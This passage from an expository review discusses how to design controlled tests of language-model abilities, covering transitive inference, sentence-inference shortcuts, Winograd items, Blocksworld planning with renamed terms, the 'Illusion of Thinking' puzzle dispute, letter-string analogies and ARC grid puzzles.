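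Rane and colleagues then copied the animal procedure. In each trial, GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told whether its choice was correct. The words came from a list of seven with a hidden order, and each of the six neighbouring pairs appeared ten times. The model learned each pair within three to five trials. On new pairs away from the ends of the list, it scored 40%, which is roughly chance. The researchers conclude that it lacked a general ability for transitive inference.

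That conclusion is stronger than the result allows. GPT-4o was not told that the words had an order, and "correct" does not imply one. Vasconcelos discusses the same objection to the animal test, using liking as the example. If John likes Jessica and Jessica likes David, it doesn't follow that John likes David. A system that is perfect at transitive inference might reasonably treat the six pairs as unrelated facts. If so, P(pass | capability) is well below 1 in this condition, and the failure is weak evidence against the capability. It does show that the success with stated comparisons did not carry over to this format.

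Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found a rival strategy to transitive inference by looking inside small networks they had trained. The networks saw all the neighbouring pairs of a new seven-item list in their input and had to judge one of those pairs. They learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. This strategy does not work on new pairs from the middle of the list, and the networks showed no transitive inference there. They still did better than chance on new pairs that included the first or last item, because an end item appears with only one neighbour and always wins or always loses. Vasconcelos's warning about end items therefore applies to networks as well as pigeons. The same kind of network did learn to make the inference when the researchers included non-neighbouring pairs in training.

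End items may also have affected a finding about *symbolic distance*, the number of steps between two items in the order. People and animals usually find distant pairs easier than close ones, and Rane and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o. But they tested every pair, and the most distant pairs in a list of seven always include an end item, so a model that only recognises the ends would produce the same pattern.

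Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, left out the end items and used the distance between items to distinguish two ways of making the inference. A system that has learned a rank for each item can compare two ranks directly, and its accuracy should rise with distance because distant ranks are easier to tell apart. If a system instead works through the stated relations one at a time, its accuracy should fall with distance, because a distant pair takes more steps and so allows more errors.

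In an experiment with 40 people, the same participants showed both patterns. Each learned an order of seven pictures from feedback. When they were tested on those pictures from memory, their accuracy rose with distance. When they saw new pictures along with clues about which beat which, their accuracy fell with distance and they took longer to answer. Of 18 language models, 15 behaved similarly. They did better on distant pairs when asked about familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and worse on distant pairs when asked about the heights of invented people from stated comparisons.

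Two models can thus reach the same average score by different methods, and the pattern of errors can indicate which method each used. Russin and colleagues checked this interpretation by altering the inside of one model. Erasing the information about rank reduced accuracy on familiar facts but not after step-by-step reasoning. Disabling 32 of the 4,096 components that select which parts of the input to use had roughly the opposite effect.

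### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing circle

A control condition that removes a rival strategy may also make the task harder to understand. In the dispute over whether babies prefer helpers, one side argues that this happened. In the original 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, the circle bounced after being helped, and the experiment did not control for the bounce.

In 2012, Scarf's group moved the bounce between scenes to test whether babies liked helpers or bouncing. Babies who like helpers should choose the helper wherever the bounce occurs, but these babies chose whichever character appeared with the bounce, as expected if they liked bouncing.

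Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's scenes could have hidden the circle's goal. A baby who does not notice the goal cannot recognise help and has little except the bounce to base a choice on, so this explanation fits Scarf's results too. In terms of the ratio, Hamlin was arguing that the new scenes had lowered P(chooses helper | capability).

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recounts a 2024 null result from 37 laboratories, which undermines the finding that both sides had been trying to explain. Babies may still be able to tell helping from hindering but not care which shape they pick up. Replicating the basic effect before running elaborate controls would have avoided much of the argument.

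### Inference between sentences

AI researchers have their own test of inference, called *natural language inference*. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gets about a third of the items right.

A simple check is to hide the premise. Nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so a system should do no better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a basic text classifier, given only the hypotheses, correctly classified about 67% of the items in one leading benchmark and 53% in another. The people paid to write the items had left clues. For example, when asked for a contradiction, they often wrote a sentence containing "no" or "nobody".

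This control shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular model uses it, because a model that reads both sentences properly would get the same items right. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) looks for similar weaknesses in newer benchmarks and reports that simple features of the items can predict the answers.

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models answered "implies" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Far more of the training items with complete overlap supported this shortcut than contradicted it, so the researchers wrote items on which it fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. The right answer was "implies" for half of their items, so a model that always used the shortcut would score 50% overall, getting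 nearly all of that half right and nearly all of the rest wrong.

The leading models of the time came close to this pattern. BERT, a Google model from 2018, for example, scored well on the ordinary benchmark but far below chance on the items that the shortcut gets wrong. If the new sentences had merely been hard for the model, it would have made errors in both halves, so the lopsided errors are stronger evidence of the shortcut than a low overall score would be.

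Later, larger models than BERT did much better on these items, so the result can't be used to judge current systems. But larger models can fail in another way, by answering from what they already know instead of from the premises. Russin and colleagues gave 22 openly available language models lists of comparisons that were either true or reversed, and told them to use only the comparisons given. A reversed list might state, for example, that a country with few people has more than a populous one. When the models answered immediately, they were more accurate on the true lists than on the reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Letting them reason in writing first improved accuracy on the reversed lists in 98 of the 110.

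People show the same interference. Participants who ordered animals by weight from shuffled statements did worse than those given true statements, particularly when the right answer conflicted with the real weights. Reversed premises are therefore a useful control for prior knowledge, but a lower score on them does not indicate that a system cannot infer. The tester should compare that score with people's scores and with the same system's score when it has room to reason.

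### Rivals that nobody listed

All these controls test rival explanations that somebody thought of, and a control can create new ones. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 on whether macaques can judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so a monkey could go by the total area. The experimenters made the total area equal, but then pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so a monkey could go by size. They varied the sizes as well, and used seven sets of pictures in all to control for the alternatives they had identified.

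Language models can pass tests in more unexpected ways because their training text contains so much. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system has to work out what "it" refers to, for example in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase. Levesque and colleagues wanted items that people find easy but that a system could not solve from simple restrictions on which words go together, or from word statistics in a large collection of text. They believed that a system would then have to use common sense.

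When flaws in the original items became clear, other researchers tried to automate the search for other ways to pass. Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, published in 2019, with about 44,000 similar items, and used an algorithm to filter out those that a system could answer from word associations. The best models of the time scored below 80%, compared with 94% for people. Later models closed most of that gap too. The filter removed only items with associations that its algorithm could detect, and a stronger model may pick up others.

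The scores support the functional claim that these models can resolve ambiguous pronouns in short sentences of this type. The designers wanted to show more broadly that a system which passes has common sense, and the challenge ended without settling that. One difficulty is that written text contains a lot of common-sense knowledge, such as that large things do not fit into small ones. A model that has learned this knowledge from text may answer every item of this kind exactly as a person with common sense would. Until someone works out where the two would behave differently, no one can run a control condition to distinguish them.

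## Keeping the problem and changing its wording, with planning as the example

Unlike Winograd items, which only make sense in ordinary words, planning problems can be posed without familiar words. Whether a plan is correct depends only on the rules, so a tester can rename everything and check whether the score drops.

### How a program checks a plan

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state lists the facts that are true at one moment, such as "block A is on block B". Each action has *preconditions*, facts that must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, facts that it makes true or false. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.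 Researchers usually write the rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs can read.

In one Blocksworld problem, block A sits on block B, block C stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The accompanying table lists the four steps that solve it, in ordinary words and in those of Mystery Blocksworld, PlanBench's renamed variant. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it.

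| Ordinary action | What must be true first | Renamed action | What must be true first, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | Feast A from B | A craves B, province A, harmony |
| Put down A | The hand holds A | Succumb A | Pain A |
| Pick up B | B is clear, B is on the table, the hand is empty | Attack B | Province B, planet B, harmony |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | Overcome B from C | Pain B, province C |

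A checking program starts with the list of true facts and goes through the plan one action at a time. It checks that the action's preconditions are on the list, stops if one is missing, and otherwise updates the list. If a plan left out "put down A", the program would reject "pick up B" because the hand would still be holding A. The program doesn't compare the plan with a reference answer, so it accepts any valid plan. The standard checker is called VAL.

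The renamed prompt lists the same rules in the new vocabulary. For example, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony. Afterwards, those facts are false and the object has pain. The starting facts are that A craves B, A and C have province, B and C have planet, and there is harmony. The goal is for B to crave C. To a program that searches through states, the two versions are the same problem.

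### Results from 2024 to 2026

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten language models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. No model reached 5% on the renamed versions of the same problems, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 59.3% to zero.

They then tested o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (a language model trained to write out long working before it answers). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so a model might have learned its odd vocabulary from the internet. When the researchers replaced the odd words with random strings, o1-preview solved 37.3%, but they also rewrote the prompt, which may account for some of the difference. Even with ordinary names, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that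 needed at least 20 steps.

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. In a longer account, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy alone is a misleading measure of reasoning models, because each answer can take a lot of time and money.

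*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a much harder test, and its latest version includes models from 2026. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools, and VAL checked the plans. For the renamed versions, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. They also ran three conventional planners, two of them winners at the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 30 minutes per problem.

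| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

If planning means producing valid plans, these results refute the claim that language models cannot plan. They are weaker evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro plans better than Scorpion Maidu. Gemini won by 44 to 23 in the domain about making children's sandwiches and lost by 16 to 31 in the one about rovers, so a different mix of domains could reverse the ranking. The planners also ran on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

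### What a large drop shows

Valmeekam and colleagues took the near-zero scores of 2024 as a sign that ordinary language models retrieve approximate answers instead of planning. On this view, the words "block" and "stack" cue the models to recall solutions, and renaming removes those cues.

But renaming also makes a problem harder to read. A model has to keep track of arbitrary words, and the words in Mystery Blocksworld have distracting meanings. Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter blocked all the renamed problems as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain", so its lack of answers is no evidence about its planning. Scores would drop if a model had been relying on recall, but also if it found the new wording harder to read, so a drop alone hardly favours one explanation over the other.

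Valmeekam and colleagues tried to test whether GPT-4 could plan but struggled with the vocabulary. They added a dictionary to the prompt, which explained, for example, that "province" means that a block is clear. If vocabulary was the only problem, GPT-4's score should have risen towards the 35% it achieved with ordinary names, but it rose only to 10%. This evidence is not decisive, because translating the problem and then translating the plan back can introduce mistakes.

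*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) runs a more gradual version of the experiment, replacing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of facts and actions in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 of the problems with their original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all. The model always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed or illegal actions.

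The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length, so the researchers attribute the drop in performance to how interpretable the names were. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because interpretable names could help a model either remember a solution or follow the rules. With only 40 problems, the results are also too noisy to show whether performance declined steadily or fell suddenly once Blocksworld became unrecognisable.

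Plan length offers another way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose strange names only cause more slips, lowering the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. A 10-step plan then succeeds 82% of the time instead of 90%, and a 100-step plan 13% instead of 37%. If ordinary names help by triggering remembered solutions, the loss should depend more on how common the problem is in the training data than on the length of the plan.

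Debnath and colleagues found that an old planning technique provides a good independent measure of difficulty for such comparisons. It estimates how many steps a problem would need if actions never made a fact false. Across three domains, these estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. The calculation doesn't depend on what the names mean, so renaming doesn't change a problem's score.

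People would probably do worse on renamed problems too. Anyone who tries to solve the example above from the renamed columns alone is likely to slow down, and people do worse when premises contradict what they know. But Valmeekam's, Corrêa's and Debnath's groups did not give the renamed problems to people, so we can't tell how much of a model's drop in performance is specific to models.

### What a small drop shows

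Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and only 14 fewer after renaming. Some of that drop could be chance, since the model had one attempt at each problem and its score in the Transport domain rose from 30 to 34 with random names. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 53 and 64 fewer problems, drops too large to dismiss as chance.

A model might still recall solutions if it can recognise a disguised problem. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight renamed domains from their structure alone. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from rules about pushing things around a grid. The model lost seven problems in the four domains it identified and seven in the four it never identified. If recognition had been raising its score, it should have lost more in the second group. The model may have recognised other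 domains without mentioning them in its written reasoning, but the even split suggests that recognition was not essential.

Renaming cannot rule out a memorised method. Unstacking everything first works whatever the blocks are called, and Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often did this in Blocksworld. The small drop therefore supports the claim that the model can produce valid plans for these kinds of problem without help from familiar names, but testing whether it could cope with unfamiliar rules requires a separate test. A small drop also means little when the original score was low. On the rovers problems, Gemini solved 16 out of 45 before the renaming and 15 after.

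Scoring the length of the plans can expose the recipe. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. In most of them, each block needed for the goal, or *target block*, starts in a different tower. The shortest plan has

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

steps, where n is the number of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target block b. Every covering block takes two steps to remove, and every target block except the bottom one takes two steps to put in place.

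In one of their problems, 50 blocks stand in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving a block takes two steps, so the shortest plan, which moves those ten blocks and then block 3, has 22 steps. A plan that clears all six towers first has 90. VAL would accept both plans, but only the 22-step one shows that the model worked out which blocks had to be moved.

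Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some very large problems, including ones with more than 100 target blocks. In Bohnet and colleagues' series with a growing number of target blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for 21%, so for over a third its plan was valid but longer than necessary. When each tower held two target blocks, it still solved about 58%, but found the shortest plan for only 10%. These results are less impressive than the paper's description of the model as following the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision.

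Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, in which the table becomes a root and each tower a branch. Gemini still found shortest plans for large problems, although with many target blocks it began to fail earlier than in Blocksworld. This control removes the familiar picture of blocks without using nonsense words, so the complaint about reading difficulty applies less to it than to Mystery Blocksworld. They also report that conventional planners failed on problems that Gemini solved, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds, so this is weak evidence about what the planners can do.

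### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Besides renaming the terms in a problem, a tester can keep the wording and make the problem larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) did this with four puzzles, and its results set off a public argument about whether reasoning models reason at all.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and stacking blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at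 each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

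**Impossible puzzles.** Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in the larger puzzles, so the models had been scoring zero on impossible problems. The Apple group later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

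In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave solvable versions of the puzzle to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because the size of the boat also matters. The solver can repeat a simple pattern when the boat holds four, but has very few workable sequences when four or five pairs must cross in a boat for three.

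**Output limits.** Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, or stopped because the answers were getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits into 64,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution does not. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks. A shortage of space also cannot explain why the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, as Shojaee and colleagues report.

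Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the same explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

A solution is correct only if every move is correct, so a model that gets each move right with probability p completes m moves without error with probability p^m. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calculates that even with p = 0.9999, a model would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. With p = 0.99, it would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of nine-disk puzzles. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy on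 each move stays the same.

The Apple group's data do not fit a constant error rate very well. If p were the same for every puzzle, the first mistake would tend to come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The group also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still collapsed. That excludes unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable word can still make a wrong move.

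The Tower of Hanoi requires little planning once the player knows the method, because a simple rule determines each move. Khan and colleagues therefore interpret the models' failure when given the algorithm as a failure to carry out steps, not to devise them. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. Asking for a program avoids the long answer, but the models may be recalling the program, since Tower of Hanoi programs are a standard teaching example and probably appear many times in the training data.

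*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) shows that length alone can make a model fail, even when there is nothing to plan. The researchers reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between, so the only solution is to keep walking in one direction. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves. The researchers suggest that the models miscounted the length of the corridor. Results improved only modestly when a conventional planner found the moves and the models just had to describe the corridor to it, so the remaining failures are unlikely to be planning failures.

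GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift problem in Corrêa and colleagues' test, so a general limit of 25 steps cannot explain its trouble with corridors. The corridor is a row of identical squares, which makes it easy to lose count, whereas every passenger in the lift problem has a name.

The strongest evidence of a planning failure in the dispute comes from the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, because it is short and requires some search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it but solved 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had little difficulty with River Crossing puzzles of that size, so the failure shows a weakness in particular models from early 2025 rather than a limit on reasoning models in general.

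### Designing a test that separates the causes

Each explanation in the dispute predicts a different result when the tester changes one feature of the puzzle.

| Suspected cause of failure | Change to the test | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle is impossible | Have a planner search every reachable state first | The planner finds no solution |
| The answer is too long | Ask for a few moves at a time | Large puzzles now succeed |
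| Slips accumulate | Measure p on single moves from correct positions | Whole solutions succeed about p^m of the time |
| The model cannot find a method | Supply the method | Success rises sharply |
| The model loses track of the position | Ask which moves are legal in a given position | Many answers are wrong |

When a tester asks for one move at a time, each request must start from a correct position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had each request continue from the model's own last position, so one bad move could ruin the attempt. Their method tests for a shortage of space but does not stop errors from accumulating.

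*ACPBench Hard* tests models on the smaller questions a planner has to answer, such as which actions are possible in a given state. A separate program checks the answers to each kind of question. All but a few of the models in its first evaluation scored below 65%. A model that often gets such questions wrong will write invalid plans even if its overall strategy is good.

Testers should also include some impossible problems and score them separately, because recognising that no plan exists is part of planning. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. When the problems used random names, it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, so testers have to count both kinds of error.

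For the remaining failures, the checking program can record the first error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish an unreadable answer, an illegal action, a legal plan that misses the goal and a false claim that the problem is impossible. They tested four models with various prompts on 50 problems, ten of them impossible. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it had to write the whole plan in advance, but across the experiments the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible ones.

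The tester can then compare these measurements with the p^m prediction. A model that gets 99.9% of single moves right should finish the 255 moves for eight disks about 77% of the time, if its errors are independent. If it never finishes, accumulated slips do not explain the failure, and the tester should look at how the model's performance changes over a long answer.

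## Using unfamiliar rules to test abstraction

A system can solve a renamed planning problem with a memorised method, so testing whether it can work out a new method requires a rule it has not seen before. The usual test shows the system a few examples of the rule and asks it to apply the rule to a new case. This is meant to test *abstraction*, which means picking out what several cases have in common and ignoring the rest. Designers hoped that only systems with this ability could pass.

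### Letter strings and altered rules

Suppose the string abc changes to abd. How should pqrs change? Most people answer pqrt, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives pqrd, so passing the test also depends on preferring the same rule as most people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles of this kind in 1985.

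In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on four sets of analogy problems, one of which used letter strings. According to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, GPT-3 did better than people on three of the sets and nearly as well on the other.

GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so other researchers changed it. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), invented an alphabet and made letters move two places instead of one. Martha Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), gave people and GPT models problems that used either an alphabet with some letters reordered or one made of symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as on the original problems, but the GPT models did substantially worse.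 Lewis and Mitchell saw a similar pattern in most of their variants of two other problem sets from Webb's study, one using grids of digits and the other using short stories.

Webb and colleagues replied, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), that the changed alphabets also tested counting. A model can recall which letter follows s in the ordinary alphabet, but in a shuffled one it has to find the letter in a list and count along, and language models at the time counted badly. GPT-4 solved shuffled-alphabet problems about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting, and did significantly worse when it couldn't.

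This result makes it hard to blame the failures on an inability to see the analogy, because GPT-4 had to work out the rule before any code could apply it. But the experiment supports a claim about GPT-4 with a code tool, whereas the 2023 claim was about a language model on its own.

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on tasks with altered rules, in arithmetic and several other areas. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 28 is 64 rather than 63. A person who understands column addition has to change only one step. GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, which suggests that its skill depended partly on familiarity with base-10 sums.

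Wu's group also used a *comprehension check*, an easy question to test whether the solver understands the altered rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (10). Lewis and Mitchell included similar checks for their shuffled alphabets. A model that passes the check but fails the problem probably understood the instructions, though it may make mistakes when one answer requires several such steps.

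The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and researchers have since tested newer ones mostly on puzzles with coloured grids.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet made the main argument for grid puzzles in 2019. He pointed out that a system can become skilled at one task through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice, as chess programs have, and be useless at everything else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula for a single task is:

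intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

On Chollet's measure, a system that learns a rule from three examples scores higher than an otherwise identical system that needs 3,000. His full formula averages over many tasks and measures its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. His benchmark is designed to keep the prior knowledge and experience that solvers need small and equal for all of them.

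The benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet published 800. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, then a new grid that the solver has to transform in the same way. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the examples are supposed to be the solver's only experience of it. Solvers should need only the prior knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that the world contains objects, that some quantities are larger than others, and that one shape can be inside another.

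Grids can have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. Language models usually receive them as digits, with 0 for black, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, use an ARC puzzle with grids of only three rows, separated here by slashes:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
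| Test | 0 0 5 / 5 0 0 / 0 5 0 | ? |

Each input row has one grey cell, and each output row has a single colour. The output row is green if the grey cell is on the right, yellow if it is in the middle and red if it is on the left. The answer is therefore 3 3 3 / 2 2 2 / 4 4 4. A solver gets credit only if every cell is correct.

The demonstration in the table also fits a simpler rule, "top row green, middle row yellow, bottom row red". Another demonstration in the same puzzle excludes that rule, because all three grey cells are on the right and the whole output is green. But no set of demonstrations excludes every alternative. A program that other researchers wrote to generate more examples of this puzzle divides wider grids into three regions and colours each row according to the region its grey cell is in. That rule also fits all the demonstrations, although a solver would have little reason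 to think of it.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, a contest called the ARC Prize offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of 100 unpublished puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of a different unpublished set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

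Chollet and colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, reports that the best entry that year solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched the previous best scores with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The contest entries caught up in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning programs can run offline, so they did not get their scores by sending the puzzles to a commercial model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already announced that the benchmark would not be used in another official contest. The newer ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games.

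These scores show that AI systems can solve unfamiliar grid puzzles. They don't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because they don't account for how much a system already knew. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per puzzle as a measure of efficiency, but cost reflects how much computing a system uses, not its prior knowledge. Large language models have already learned from an enormous body of text, and developers have reportedly trained some models, including o3, on public ARC puzzles.

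### Right answers from unintended rules

If several rules can fit the demonstrations, a correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it. Researchers have studied this problem with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles simpler than those in ARC and based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced it in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), partly because they thought ARC might be too hard to be informative. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was then far behind people on ConceptARC.

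By 2025, o3 was getting 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong.

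In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each coded as a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort their digits and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer to the test. On a row such as 3 5 8, both rules give 5. On 8 3 5, the intended rule gives 3 but Claude's still gives 5, so a row like this would be a good control condition. Claude's rule also depends on the numerical values of the digits, which the designers meant to be arbitrary labels for colours.

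When the models could use code, the shares of correct grids that came with the intended rule were:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% of the rules that could be classified |

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. For nearly a fifth of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids came from unintended rules, the human figure would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since people often explain simple ideas badly, but the true gap could be well below 18 points. People also saw coloured images, and nobody has tested whether they would use numerical shortcuts if given digits.

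A model may also state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of cases, including when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules useful evidence, although two different rules can produce the same grid. The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated 48 test cases three times, a model's rule received the same classification every time in only about 55% of cases.

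Even with these weaknesses, the study is evidence that a model can produce a correct grid without using the intended abstraction. A defender of the test can reply that a rule such as Claude's is still a general rule worked out from a few examples, and that the model did what it was asked because the puzzle allowed two rules. This reply supports the claim that a model can find some rule that fits, but not the claim that it finds the rule a person would. The second claim matters more for predicting performance on new cases, where the two rules can give different answers.

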